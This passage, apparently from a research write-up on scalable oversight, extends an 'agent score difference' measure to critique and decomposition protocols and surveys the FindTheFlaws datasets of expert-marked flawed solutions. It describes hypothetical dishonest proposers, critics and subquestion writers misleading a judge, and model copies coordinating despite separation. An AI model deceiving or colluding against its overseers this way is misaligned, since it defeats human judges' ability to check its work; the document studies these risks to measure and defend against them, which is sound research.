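More generally, ASD assumes that a model told to defend a false answer will do so about as well as a model whose own goal was to deceive the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later work look at the worst scores as well as the average, because a single undetected dangerous output might be enough for an AI system to cause harm.

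### Extending the score to critique and decomposition

The experiment had no critique or decomposition condition, but critique would be fairly easy to add. Each question would need one right and one wrong answer, and the judge would see them separately to avoid the two-option problem. A critic would review each answer without knowing whether it was right, and the judge would return a probability that the answer is right instead of a list of flaws.

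The two binary search programs show how this would work. Without critiques, the judge gave the correct program 0.70 and the broken one 0.90. The ASD is therefore log(0.70) − log(0.90), or −0.25, and a proposer would get a higher reward for submitting the broken program. After the most damaging critiques, the scores fell to 0.45 and 0.20, which raises the ASD to 0.81, so the proposer would get a higher reward for submitting the correct program.

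That score covers only the proposer, but the critic would also earn rewards in training, so it would need its own score. Researchers could have the critic give an honest verdict on an answer in one run and a dishonest verdict on the same answer in another, then compare how strongly the judge believed each. A format could do well on the proposer's score and badly on the critic's, for instance if the judge accepted every objection, true or false.

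Decomposition is harder to score because nobody argues for an answer and the researchers would have to decide which model might lie. One candidate is the model that writes the subquestions, if a model writes them. In the binary search example, an honest model would ask whether line 4 always gives a position between `lo` and `hi`. A dishonest model would ask whether line 4 computes an average, and let the judge draw the wrong conclusion from a true reply. If the judge was 95% sure of the right answer in the honest run and 80% sure of the wrong answer in the dishonest run, the ASD would be log(0.95) − log(0.80), or about 0.17.

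The other candidates are the copies that answer the subquestions. They don't see the main question, so they can't work out which lie would help, and the researchers would have to tell each one what to say. Planting one false sub-answer at a time would show which sub-answers the judge's conclusion depends on. Planting several that fit together would test whether the judge could resist copies that had somehow coordinated despite being kept apart, which is a more worrying possibility.

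### Datasets that mark the error

All of these measures give a judge full credit for rejecting a wrong answer, even if the judge's reason is imaginary. *FindTheFlaws*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, offers a way to check the reason as well. It consists of five datasets of long solutions and arguments in which experts have marked what is wrong:

| Dataset | Subject | Reliable items | What the experts marked |
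|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 | Problems in GPT-4's reasoning |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 382 | The first wrong step |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, finance | 190 | The first wrong step |
| Python650 | Programming | 1,266 | Problems in arguments for and against each program |
| CELS | Law, surgery, Lojban | 372 | Each sentence, as correct, flawed or ambiguous |

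The researchers scored models on their verdicts and on whether they identified the error the experts found. The two scores can differ. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the mistake. The hardest test used arguments that reached the correct verdict on a program for faulty reasons. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time and human programmers did so 26% of the time, though the programmers often disagreed about what the fault was.

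Labels that mark the real error could help explain why a debate failed. If judges become less accurate as questions get harder, they may be losing track of the arguments, or debaters may be winning with false objections. The second possibility is worse for training because it rewards dishonesty. Researchers can't tell the two apart from judge accuracy alone, but with a label they can check whether the winning debater pointed to the real error.

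Python650 comes closest to a ready-made comparison of critique and debate. After exclusions, it has 316 correct programs and 317 flawed ones, each with one argument that the program works and one that it doesn't. A judge could review a program in any of four conditions:

- alone
- with the argument for it, which is a one-turn consultancy
- with the argument against it, which is a critique that has to object even to a correct program
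- with both arguments, which is a debate without replies

The programs, verdicts and scoring would be identical, so the experiment could show what a defence adds to a critique, and vice versa.

The existing arguments are too weak for a good test, though. An early version of GPT-4 wrote them, and the researchers chose flawed programs whose bugs that model had missed. According to the longer 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*, the experts found problems in the argument for the correct verdict on 323 of 648 programs. Researchers would do better to keep the programs and have a current model write new arguments, with replies if they want to test rebuttal. They would also need a weak judge, since the best model in the 2026 paper scored an F1 of 0.98 on these programs without help.

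GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA suit agent score difference better, because each question comes with a correct solution and a flawed one. For GPQA Diamond Plus, the researchers asked experts to make the flaws subtle enough to fool a non-expert with access to a search engine. A critic could review each solution separately, and the researchers could check whether the critic named the first wrong step. Four of the flawed TheoremQA solutions still reach the right answer by accident, so the judge would have to assess the solution and not just the final answer.

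The medical labels warrant more caution. In the larger of the two reviewer groups, each clinician agreed with the official answer key on only 51% to 59% of the questions. The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions because neither of the two clinicians who answered them had chosen the official answer.

The datasets lack most of what an experiment on decomposition would need. Marking the first error doesn't show which later steps are sound. CELS labels every sentence, so people could judge one sentence at a time, roughly as Ought's participants judged one step at a time. But a sentence from a finished argument isn't a subquestion with its own answer, and it may make no sense without the sentence before it. The labels also don't record whether the sentences together support the conclusion, which is where several of Ought's false claims went undetected.

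The sentence labels can't easily be combined into a verdict. In the Lojban part of CELS, the experts marked 1,102 of 1,938 sentences as flawed, although half of the arguments defended the right answer. A rule that rejected any argument with a flawed sentence would probably reject many arguments for right answers.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, and that nobody yet knows how often this holds for difficult research tasks. To test this, researchers would need a dataset with a correct answer for every subquestion and a label for every inference that joins them. They could then give some people the parts and others the whole, and compare their error rates. They would also need several people to judge each part, to find out whether their mistakes are independent or they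 all make the same one.
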